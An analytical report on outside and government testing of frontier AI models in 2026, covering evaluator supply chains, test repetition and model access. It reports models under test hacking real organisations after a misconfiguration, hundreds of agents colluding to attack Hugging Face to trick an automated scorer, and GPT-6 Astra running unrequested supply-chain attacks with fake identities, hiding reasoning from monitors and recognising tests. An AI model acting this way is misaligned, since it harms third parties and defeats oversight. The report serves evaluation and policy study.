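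Irregular told the developers about the breaches in late July, about two months after Google's incidents in May, according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026). The four companies announced the breaches separately over seven weeks, which made one problem at a supplier look like a series of unrelated escapes. Irregular later confirmed that the breaches were all part of the same issue.

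The parties agree on the basic cause but emphasise different things:

- Irregular says in Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it runs such tests routinely to assess whether a model poses a security risk. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, told Globes that a single configuration error had let the models reach the internet. The company denies that the models made a sophisticated escape.
- OpenAI describes capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. It says a misconfiguration gave the models internet access. Constantin adds that OpenAI blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular and that the models had been told they were in a simulation.
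- Anthropic found that its models had hacked three organisations after it began its own review, Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*, reports. Irregular's technology chief, Omer Nevo, told Globes that not all of Anthropic's cases involved Irregular. He attributed one partly to instructions that Anthropic had given the model and that Irregular couldn't see.
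- Meta said a misconfiguration by Irregular had given its model internet access and that the model had exploited a security flaw in another company's service, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). It promised to publish a full account once it had the facts.
- Google said its model had guessed login details and entered sites it believed were part of the test, but stopped each time, according to Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*. Google made sure that someone informed the three companies affected. It hadn't thought a public announcement necessary because the model had caused no damage.

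Antena 3 also links Irregular to the break-in at Hugging Face. Lahav denies any involvement, and OpenAI treats that incident separately.

Constantin argues that one misconfigured test environment shows a problem with managing suppliers, whereas four companies independently losing control of their models would show something about what models can do. That seems right about how the models got online, but it doesn't fully explain what they did next. Google says its model stopped once it identified the systems as real. Nevo describes an Anthropic model that failed to break into its assigned target and then found others on the internet, though he says it still believed it was inside the test. The incidents are poor evidence that four models each learned to escape, but they give some evidence about how models behave when a barrier fails.

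Critics disagreed about who should have prevented this. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor that keeping models off the internet is a basic control. Osmonbekov reports that Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, was surprised that the developers weren't watching their models in real time. Matt Fredrikson, the head of Gray Swan, suggested to Semafor that following every existing best practice may no longer be enough. UK AISI's agents also acted against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test, which gives his view some support.

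Irregular has since cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new way to contain them, according to Semafor's source. It also plans a white paper on internet access during tests. But Irregular was still conducting its audit when it said there were no active problems, and one critic told The Record that an outside reader couldn't verify anything in its post. The post gave no dates, named nobody responsible for the corrections and set no criteria for checking them.

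### What a second specialist would change

If the four developers had used four different testers, the configuration error would probably have affected only one developer. Four less experienced testers might have made more mistakes between them, so there might not have been fewer incidents overall. But a developer could have used another tester while one repaired its systems.

Nevo told Globes that Irregular had lost no clients and that its relationships with them had grown stronger. If so, the developers may have stayed because they were satisfied with the correction or because they had few alternatives. It would be easier to tell which if several firms offered comparable tests.

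Nevo also said that Irregular helps improve models' defences and train them to be safer. This could make its advice better informed, but it could also mean that the firm judges models it has helped to shape. Before the Enron scandal, the company's auditor, Arthur Andersen, was in a similar position because it could audit work it had helped to design. It earned $27 million from Enron for consulting and $25 million for auditing, according to Brundage and colleagues.

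A second evaluator adds most when it uses different methods from the first, as is also true when an institute checks a developer's results. Two cyber firms that test a model on the same practice network could miss the same ability. They would be less likely to miss it if one of them studied the model's internal activity instead.

One objection to having two specialists for every domain is that there aren't enough of them. Developers would also have to share sensitive models more widely. A second evaluator could instead review the first one's methods and some of its records, which would cost less than repeating every test. Developers could also test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. They have the necessary skills and computers, but each competes with the company it is judging.

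### An investigation instead of a test

In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the Hugging Face break-in to find out what the agents had done and why. Unlike a commissioned test, which normally starts with an ability or weakness the client wants to measure, this investigation started after the harm had happened.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a joint investigation by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, who was contracting with METR. The three worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, without payment from the company. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of the agents' work and let them run unusually large numbers of AI queries to analyse the material.

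They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used a message board that OpenAI hadn't authorised, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received impossible tasks and were looking for ways to trick the automated scorer. They seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. An ordinary cyber test might have shown that such agents could break into a company, but not that hundreds of them would cooperate to do it for this reason.

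The investigators gave some figures as estimates. They had to reconstruct when messages were sent, and their message-sorting software was especially unreliable at separating attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to alter the agents' records.

OpenAI also limited the investigation to seven agreed questions and mostly to one week in July. It excluded earlier incidents during training, a later breach of OpenAI's own systems, the company's internal investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. So the investigators could explain much of what the agents did, but they couldn't judge whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner or had since fixed the problem.

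OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general account of its scope and terms. In return, the investigators could state whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an agreed description, and they reported that it had not, except where they noted otherwise. OpenAI also suggested changes, and the investigators corrected errors and revised the report's structure, emphasis and tone. This arrangement was more open than most commissioned tests, but OpenAI still had some influence over how the findings read.

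OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day as the investigators' 91-page analysis, according to Fortune (2026). The investigators hadn't seen OpenAI's account or checked its claims beforehand, so their report shouldn't count as confirmation of it.

METR has since called for deeper independent investigations into the causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. In the most thorough investigations, developers would also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changed. This would require far more cooperation from a developer than allowing six days on its premises. METR suggests starting with a narrower investigation so that the public gets the basic facts sooner.

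## How far do government tests repeat the developers' own, and is the repetition useful?

Developers and government institutes test many of the same risks, but judging by what they publish, they rarely run the same tests. Two testers share a domain if, for example, both examine hacking ability. They share a test set if they also use the same tasks, and a method if they give the model the same tools, time and instructions and score its answers the same way.

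### The joint tests of 2024

In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test advanced models together and to share access, research and staff. According to UK AISI's blog, they then jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before deployment, and announced the tests in November and December.

Because they worked together, the two governments didn't have to repeat each other's tests, but they could still repeat the developers' tests. Britain's AI Security Institute thought some of this overlap was worthwhile. In October 2024 it argued that outside testers often have no conflict of interest when they check companies' claims or choose which risks to test. It also expected to find abilities and weaknesses that developers had missed, so that the developers could improve their safeguards. It didn't offer to certify any model as safe, because it considered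 the science too young.

The institute also asked developers for the results of their internal tests, which it used to calibrate its own. Comparing the results can reveal an ability that the company's engineers found but the institute failed to draw out. But testers who know the company's result might stop looking once they have matched it. The institute writes and approves its methods, and a draft of its report, before it receives the model, which offers some protection against this. It does so mainly to save time, and it leaves the final prompts and tools open until testing starts.

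### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic tests its models' hacking ability. In April 2026, UK AISI used its own tasks to test the same ability in Claude Mythos Preview and found continued improvement on short exercises and significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

The institute's main contribution was a comparison with another company's models. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute has 95 short cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty. On the expert-level tasks, Mythos Preview had an average pass rate of 68.6%, compared with 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 48.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 is too small to rank them with confidence, but it suggests that two rival companies had reached about the same level by the spring.

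Developers' own results rarely allow such comparisons. OpenAI mostly compares a new model with its own earlier ones, and comparing two companies' scores reveals little if the companies used different tasks or computing budgets. UK AISI gives every model the same tasks, so in July it could also estimate how far open models lag behind closed ones. Two recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

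### GPT-6 Astra

Several organisations tested GPT-6 Astra, and their results show different degrees of repetition:

| What they tested | Testers | Same test set? | Same method? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of virology | OpenAI and SecureBio | Yes | Nearly |
| Control over written reasoning | OpenAI and UK AISI | Not stated | Similar |
| Hacking ability | OpenAI and UK AISI | No | No |
| Staying within limits during hard hacking tasks | OpenAI and UK AISI | No | No |

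The virology test comes closest to pure duplication, although the group that repeated it, SecureBio, is an independent evaluator rather than a government institute. OpenAI tested Astra on SecureBio's 322 questions and reported a score of 55.8%. SecureBio reported 57.8%, but it left out the questions that Astra refused to answer. If OpenAI had done the same, its score would have been about 60%. SecureBio's run is evidence that OpenAI reported its result honestly, but it adds almost no new information about Astra.

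SecureBio learned more from tests that OpenAI hadn't run. In one, a version of Astra that doesn't refuse requests had to rebuild biological AI models from published papers. It reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI has since studied a similar question with coding agents, to find out whether restricting access to these models still works if an agent can rebuild them.

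#### Written reasoning

OpenAI found that Astra was much better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought when told to. UK AISI found the same, with Astra following the instruction in 93% of samples and Sol in 48%. OpenAI's figures were lower for both models, but the conclusion doesn't depend on one team's test.

UK AISI also measured how well Astra solves maths problems without writing out its reasoning. Astra's time horizon, meaning the length of problem it solves 50% of the time, was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. If the estimate is roughly right, a monitor that reads the chain of thought could miss much more than before.

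UK AISI also found a problem by using the model as a customer does. OpenAI gives customers summaries of the model's chain of thought, and up to 80% of these were missing during long simulated cyber tasks. Anyone who relied on the summaries to watch for misbehaviour would have missed much of the model's reasoning. OpenAI's staff might not have noticed, because they can see the full chain of thought.

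OpenAI went further than UK AISI on the most important question, whether Astra can evade monitors. UK AISI didn't test this directly and made no claim about how easy the model is to monitor overall.

#### Hacking ability

OpenAI had already rated Astra Critical for cyber when UK AISI published its results in December. Some of OpenAI's evidence came from long laboratory attacks on real software, which its experts supervised without giving Astra any ideas. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the model broke out of a browser's protections and gained full control of a hardened operating system. The attack on the official version of the browser took 41 hours, including 29 on a version that turned out to lack some protections.

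*Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes Irregular's own tests before release, which used current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of 226 tasks, compared with 34 for Sol, but it solved none of the seven hardest and made no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Someone who had seen only this result might have doubted that Astra met a threshold about well-protected systems. OpenAI's own test had more alarming results, perhaps because its experts let Astra use up to 64 helper agents at its highest level of effort, or perhaps because the two organisations mean different things by "hardened".

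A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level by meeting either of two conditions. One concerns finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many systems, which OpenAI's laboratory attacks test most directly. The other concerns planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target. UK AISI's Zero Energy test is better evidence for this second condition because it measured whether a model could take over a company network when given only a goal.

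Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). But the network was small and had no cloud services, and the institute had turned off one Windows security feature for technical reasons. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than the institute intended. So the test supports OpenAI's rating but doesn't prove that Astra could break into a typical large company.

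#### Staying within limits

OpenAI and UK AISI both tested whether models attack things they shouldn't while they struggle with a hard hacking task. The two tests ranked Astra and Sol in opposite orders:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: the model attacks a forbidden target hidden in the test equipment | 0% | 55.4% |
| UK AISI: the model completes an unrequested supply-chain attack in a simulation | 29.2% | 6.3% |

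In a supply-chain attack, someone inserts malicious code into software that other people rely on. UK AISI's test simulates a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts have failed and internet access seems to have been left on by accident. Other AI models generate all the responses the tested model sees, so it can't harm any real system.

Astra completed attacks, created fake identities to deceive software developers, and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5, an older model, never completed an attack. Astra often asked for permission first, which neither older model did, but it sometimes treated an automated reply as approval. The institute had switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block this kind of activity.

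UK AISI published these rates on 28 September. OpenAI's system card, released earlier that month, gives a lower figure for the institute's test of Astra, 60 of 499 runs, or about 12%. The two figures may reflect different versions of the test or different ways of counting, so the exact rate is less certain than the finding that Astra sometimes does this. When the institute stated more explicitly that the internet was off limits, Astra misbehaved in only 2 of 500 runs, so much of the problem seems to come from unclear instructions.

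Both results could be correct. OpenAI designed its test after the break-in at Hugging Face, while UK AISI based its test on recent cases of models attacking real open-source projects. Astra may have learned to leave test equipment alone but not other people's software. OpenAI warned that its result was limited evidence about other tasks, but a reader who saw only the 0% might have concluded that the problem was largely solved.

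The main weakness of the institute's test is that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation, sometimes for good reasons. If Astra attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation, the result is much less worrying. But in earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before attacking. UK AISI concluded that Astra could possibly attack outside a simulation, and was still running experiments on the question when OpenAI published the card.

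The same doubt applies to reassuring results. In Apollo Research's tests, 41.1% of Astra's samples at one level of effort and 50.6% at the highest included a mention that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

### An illustrative calculation

Testers who repeat a test could have spent the time on a risk that nobody has tested. The following calculation compares the two choices using invented numbers.

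Suppose that a model is dangerous in some domain, and that a tester misses the danger with probability q = 0.3. The chance that two equally good testers both miss it is:

q² + ρq(1 − q)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two testers' misses. It is 0 if they miss dangers independently and 1 if they always miss the same ones, which would make the second test useless. The first term of the formula is the chance that both miss a danger when their misses are independent, and the second is the extra chance due to correlation.

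| | Independent testers (ρ = 0) | Similar testers (ρ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that both miss the danger | 0.09 | 0.216 |
| Reduction due to the second test | 0.21 | 0.084 |
| Reduction due to a first test in an untested domain | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| How many times greater the first domain's stakes must be for repetition to win | 3.3 | 8.3 |

A first test in an untested domain does more than repeating an existing test, because it lowers the chance of missing a danger from 1 to 0.3. Repetition is the better choice only if the stakes, meaning the likelihood of the danger multiplied by the harm it would do, are much higher in the domain that already has a test.

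In general, the stakes must be more than 1/(q(1 − ρ)) times as great. Repetition is therefore more worthwhile when the first test is poor. For an independent second test, the stakes must be more than twice as great if the first tester misses half of all dangers, and more than ten times as great if it misses one in ten. Each further test also adds less. A third independent tester at q = 0.3 lowers the chance of a miss only from 0.09 to 0.027, so the stakes must be more than about 11 times as great.

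The calculation assumes that both tests cost the same, that somebody acts on a warning, and that each domain contains a single danger. The tests of Astra's limits contradict the last assumption. UK AISI's test was a second test of misalignment, but close to a first test of unrequested supply-chain attacks. A second test with a new method can therefore be worth more than the calculated value.

### The case for repetition

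One argument for repetition is the developer's conflict of interest. Nothing in the results for Astra suggests that OpenAI hid a problem. It published UK AISI's unflattering findings and also reported that Astra had become harder to monitor. But OpenAI knew that outsiders were testing the model too, which may partly explain its openness. If so, repetition can be useful even when the second tester finds nothing new, because a company that expects a check has less to gain from a misleading result.

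Different testers also elicit different abilities. UK AISI has found that raising an agent's compute limit changes its measured ability, and even how fast the frontier seems to be moving. A developer and an institute that set different limits could therefore reach different conclusions from the same tasks. The laboratory attacks on Astra suggest that the developer will sometimes elicit more, since it knows the model well and can afford long runs. A government that finds less ability than the developer did learns that its own methods may need improving.

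Officials may also trust a government's test more than a company's. After Zero Energy, the National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Officials might have hesitated to give this advice based only on the claims of a company that sells the model.

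Governments can also repeat a test over several generations of models. UK AISI did this and showed that its experts now need hours instead of minutes to find a general way round a model's safeguards, an increase that DSIT puts at about 40-fold. The public would have less reason to believe that figure if it came from the companies whose safeguards had improved.

### The case against

Few people can run the hardest tests, and they often have little time. Apollo had three days to test Astra, with fast access to its chain of thought for only two of them. UK AISI completed four short tests of how easy Astra would be to monitor, but it didn't finish its tests on longer tasks, which would have shown more about whether the model evades monitors in practice. One of the four short tests closely resembled OpenAI's own test of control over written reasoning. Skipping it was the obvious way to save time,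 though that might not have freed enough for the longer tests.

Repeating a test is even less informative when both testers use the same benchmark. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public set of tasks based on known software flaws, but OpenAI thinks the score may be too high because the model had learned about old flaws in training. If so, another tester would probably have got the same inflated score. OpenAI also found that the public scoring software for a different benchmark, SEC-bench Pro, couldn't reliably tell whether a model had found the right flaw. Anyone who repeated the test with that software would have repeated the error. In the calculation, ρ would be close to 1.

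New tests avoid this problem, but they can take months to build and quickly become too easy. UK AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first try, Engadget reports.

Each additional test can also do harm. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. Agents tested under these conditions took action against real people and organisations, and the institute later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted an unsanctioned supply-chain attack in that incident. Mathur reports that by the time of Zero Energy the institute was testing with the internet off. This makes a test safer but less like the situations in which models have caused trouble.

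### Which kind of repetition the results support

The results for Astra support testing the same domain as the developer with a different method. UK AISI's supply-chain test changed the understanding of how Astra behaves, and Zero Energy tested a part of OpenAI's Critical threshold that the company's laboratory attacks had mostly left unresolved. Repeating the same virology questions revealed much less but took few resources, so an institute could reasonably rerun a small sample of a developer's automated tests and save its experts for tests of its own design.

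These examples probably make repetition look more useful than it usually is. Institutes have more reason to publish a surprising result than one that confirms what the developer said, and some of their work on weapons is secret. UK AISI may have repeated many of OpenAI's tests and found nothing new enough to publish.

Even a good second test may not be the best use of an institute's time. By December, OpenAI, Irregular and UK AISI had all found that Astra was much better at hacking than Sol. Testing hacking again would make sense to someone who thinks cyberattacks are ten or twenty times as serious as the risks that still have no test, but someone who thinks they are only two or three times as serious would want the next testers to work on one of those risks.

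## Who gets to test which models?

Testers can cover a risk well and still miss a particular model. UK AISI had been testing models' hacking ability for more than two years when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, but it had no access to that model. The EU AI Office can legally demand access, while testers in Britain and the United States mostly depend on developers to share new models voluntarily.

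The public often can't tell which models a government has tested. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that UK AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Ministers are reluctant to list them. In January 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether the institute had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release, as it had received Google's Gemini 3. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, answered that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

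### How Britain lost and regained access

UK AISI's access to models seemed secure in the spring of 2026. It was the only government body outside the United States to receive Claude Mythos Preview for testing in April, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reports that Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed in May to let CAISI and UK AISI test their models before release. Microsoft said that only such institutes and their partner agencies have the expertise needed to test for national security risks. Its agreement with UK AISI also covers research into how chatbots respond to people in sensitive situations.

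Meanwhile, the US government was becoming more protective of American models. Earlier in the year it had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The June executive order invited developers to give the government a model before giving it to their other trusted partners. By early August the White House had finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026).

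Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute had no access to the model. Kelly describes this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. De Zoete also wrote that Anthropic had told the institute that no organisation outside the United States had access. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quotes Anthropic's public statement that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". Reporter.gr's *ΗΠΑ* reports that Anthropic also said it was working with the US government to widen access.

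The reason is less certain. After Anthropic and OpenAI released more models on 22 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. Its unnamed sources said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An unnamed senior US official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model, and that the US government wanted to secure American systems before its partners received the models. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. OpenAI declined to comment, and the British government neither confirmed nor denied the request in its statement.

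Mint treats Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 as compliance with this request, which is plausible, but neither the letter nor Anthropic's quoted statement gives the request as the reason. The official's claim about "every" frontier model also needs some qualification, because UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in September. Either American testers finished early enough to leave UK AISI time to test it, or the government hadn't applied the policy consistently.

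On 12 October, Narayan announced that UK AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its position after Narayan lobbied for access, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. In NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, Narayan credits a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. The Indian Express notes that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access, and that Narayan didn't list all the models the institute was testing. He named only a Google model, although the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic.

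Narayan was also cautious about how long the arrangement would last. He said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

UK AISI's December results on GPT-6.2 Astra are better evidence that OpenAI is cooperating again, because the institute had a version without safeguards, which ordinary customers can't get. OpenAI had already released the model by then, and Help Net Security doesn't mention whether the institute received it before the release. The Jakarta Post reports that the institute plans more tests with other companies' models, but the article doesn't name the companies.

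### What the tests missed

UK AISI is confirmed to have gone without access to one model, Mythos 5.1, for up to six weeks. If the reports about the White House request are right, it may also have gone about three weeks without Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The institute had already tested OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, so the gap in testing was probably most serious for Anthropic's models.

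Missing Mythos 5.1 was especially unfortunate because its predecessor, Mythos 5, had attempted an unsanctioned supply-chain attack during one of UK AISI's tests. The institute couldn't check before release whether the new model would do the same. It also couldn't compare the model's hacking ability with Astra's on the same tasks, as it had compared Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 in the spring.

UK AISI couldn't have run all its usual tests anyway, because it had paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after that incident. It announced only on 1 October that it could resume most of its testing, according to the AI Security Institute's account of the pause, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By then it had tightened controls on internet access, started monitoring tests as they ran, and reassessed how it designs them. The pause would therefore have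 ruled out some cyber work on Mythos 5.1 for most of September, though perhaps not tests of the model's safeguards or knowledge of biology.

American government testers could fill part of this gap. For example, CAISI (now CAISSI) recently worked with Scale AI to develop DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models on it, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The best models answered about 67% correctly. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use.

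But a test by CAISI doesn't help the British government unless the US government shares the result, and the centre has stopped publishing its research. It may also be losing some of its independence. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report, citing an unnamed official, that three of the centre's senior staff will answer to two White House officials. One is Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whose office reportedly asked for the delay in British access. If both reports are right, he would oversee the American testers and have a say in when foreign testers could check their work.

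Independent evaluators could replace more of the work on alignment. By October, METR had employee-level access at Anthropic, deeper access than a government institute usually gets. An evaluator with such access could study whether a new Mythos model ignores limits and publish its findings. But it couldn't use British classified information or repeat UK AISI's private cyber tasks to compare the model with its rivals. Developers also grant this access voluntarily. In the White House Accord of September, six companies agreed to outside assessments of their safety controls, but the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* judges that the commitments don't go much further than earlier ones.

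### How much access a test needs

A tester who is given a model may still lack the access needed to answer the question. The table shows the access that suits some common tests.

| Access | What the tester can do | Suitable tests |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Send inputs and read the answers and refusals | Bias, emotional reliance and weaknesses in safeguards; whether the product as sold helps a novice |
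| Version without safeguards | Ask for help that the public version refuses | The most a model can do in hacking, biology or chemistry |
| Full chain of thought | Read reasoning that customers see only in summary | Misalignment; how easily a monitor could detect misbehaviour |
| Model internals | Examine or change the weights and the activity inside the model | Hidden abilities or aims; what someone could achieve by retraining the model |

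Hurel and colleagues use a three-level scale from the paper by Charnock and colleagues. The levels correspond to black-box, grey-box and white-box access. At the middle level, evaluators can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples. The highest level includes the training data and detailed records of development, which Brundage and colleagues count separately.

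A version without safeguards doesn't fit neatly on this scale, because a tester could have one and still see only its answers. For testing hacking ability, that may be more useful than a detailed view of a model that refuses to help. A tester looking for signs of deception needs the detailed view more.

OpenAI's November agreements with four evaluators gave much deeper access than outsiders usually get, and all the work described in them concerns alignment, monitoring or safeguards. According to IT Pro, Apollo Research can see training data, behaviour that OpenAI's systems have flagged, and records of how the company intervened. METR is assessing alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire is analysing models while they train, and Transluce is looking for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.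 The agreements don't give the same access to specialists in biological weapons, who may have less use for it.

### Making access secure

Developers often cite security as their reason for restricting access. Someone could, for instance, steal a model through an evaluator's account or tamper with it. The defence think tank RUSI set up a taskforce to map these risks. The taskforce consulted 39 experts, including some from AI companies and evaluators, and published its report in May 2026. Google supported the project.

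Hurel and colleagues, who wrote the report, rate how much each kind of access contributes to each kind of security risk. A "high" rating means that an attack would be much harder without that access. These are some of the ratings:

| Access | Model theft | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Querying the model | Medium | High | Low |
| Reading its internals | High | Medium | High |
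| Changing its internals | Medium | High | Medium |

Refusing to let an evaluator query a released model would protect very little, because customers can already query it. Queries do carry some risk, since a rival could collect enough answers to train a copy. Developers have a stronger case for restricting access to a model's internals, such as its weights. In 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and the full weights ended up on a public file-sharing network.

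The report has three main proposals:

- Developers, evaluators and policymakers should agree on common terms for levels of access and on which tests need which level. They should also try to stop different countries from adopting incompatible definitions.
- They should develop shared security practices. Evaluators would request only the access they need, and their login details would expire automatically. Developers could let them work with weights inside secure computing environments that prevent copying. Contracts would require evaluators to report dangerous abilities quickly, and could protect good-faith researchers from legal action.
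- They should record security incidents and use them to correct the ratings, which currently rest largely on expert judgement.

These measures would remove some of the reasons for refusing access, and several are ordinary practice in cybersecurity. But the report doesn't say how much access is enough, which is what developers and evaluators are most likely to disagree about. Many of its examples of security failures come from outside model evaluation, so they don't show how often evaluators cause leaks.

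The taskforce focused on human attackers and accidents, and largely set aside misbehaviour by models. Later, in summer 2026, models under test at Irregular and UK AISI acted against real organisations. Tighter control of the test environment might have prevented this, but a secure login wouldn't have. The taskforce also left government testers out of its study, and its measures couldn't have resolved the September dispute if the White House simply wanted American systems secured first.

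### Models that outsiders rarely test before release

De Zoete wrote that UK AISI's relationships let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". This is a sensible use of limited staff, but it favours the largest developers. If a smaller company released a model about as capable as last year's best, the institute would have little reason to prioritise it, even though the model could be dangerous if its safeguards were weak. The May agreements extended testing to more companies, all of them large.

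Once an open model is public, testers don't need the developer's permission, and they can remove its safeguards or examine its internals themselves. The AI Security Institute tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, when it measured how far open models lag behind closed ones in hacking. But if a test finds something alarming, the developer can't recall the copies people have already downloaded. Testing before release therefore matters more for open models than for closed ones, and it still depends on the developer.

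Outsiders know least about models that companies use only internally. In October, UK AISI warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks were emerging earlier, while developers were still building their models. It offered to help companies develop better practices but doesn't want to impose requirements.

OpenAI's November agreements address this problem more directly because they cover training runs and some unreleased models. But Apollo has access only to "selected" models, so it may not see every model that OpenAI's staff use. UK AISI's access is narrower still. Under its voluntary agreements, companies provide models before deployment, according to The Indian Express, so a model that a company never plans to release might not reach the institute.

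## What did the international network's joint tests do?

Government institutes have run three joint tests of AI models, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. They used these exercises mainly to learn how different teams can get comparable results from the same test. They didn't divide the risk domains among themselves, although Britain led the work on hacking twice.

The institutes work through a network that launched in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* (Jackson, 2024) reports that members signed a mission statement and reviewed the first joint test at the launch. The launch also brought more than $11 million for research into AI-generated content.

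| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, Britain | Singapore, Britain |
| Participants | The three leaders, with input from other members | All ten members | Nine members, without the United States |
| Models tested | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Two models as agents and two in hacking tests, all unnamed |
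| Subject | Maths, reading, and performance in 14 languages | Safeguards in ten languages; hacking | Data leakage and fraud in nine languages; hacking |

### November 2024: one model, three scores

The American, British and Singaporean institutes each gave the open model Llama-3.1 405B the same two public tests, one of school maths and one of reading comprehension. They wanted to see how three teams would run the same test, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. They knew that both tests were probably too easy to reveal anything new about the model.

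Singapore's institute measured a maths score of 89.9% for the model, the British institute 94.8% and the American institute 96.4%. After sharing their code and records, the teams found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's answers and extracted the final answers in different ways. Correcting these differences raised Singapore's score to 96.2%.

The reading scores differed even more, from 73.3 for the British institute to 82.7 for the American one. The American team had told the model to reason step by step and had spent longer refining its instructions, so this time the gap wasn't due to a mistake. Sharing code can remove bugs, but teams that put different amounts of effort into getting a model to perform well will keep getting different scores until they agree on what the test is for.

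The American institute also tested the model in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili. But all the worked examples in the instructions were in English, which may have widened the gap. Members concluded that native speakers could help make such tests fairer.

### February 2025: safety in ten languages

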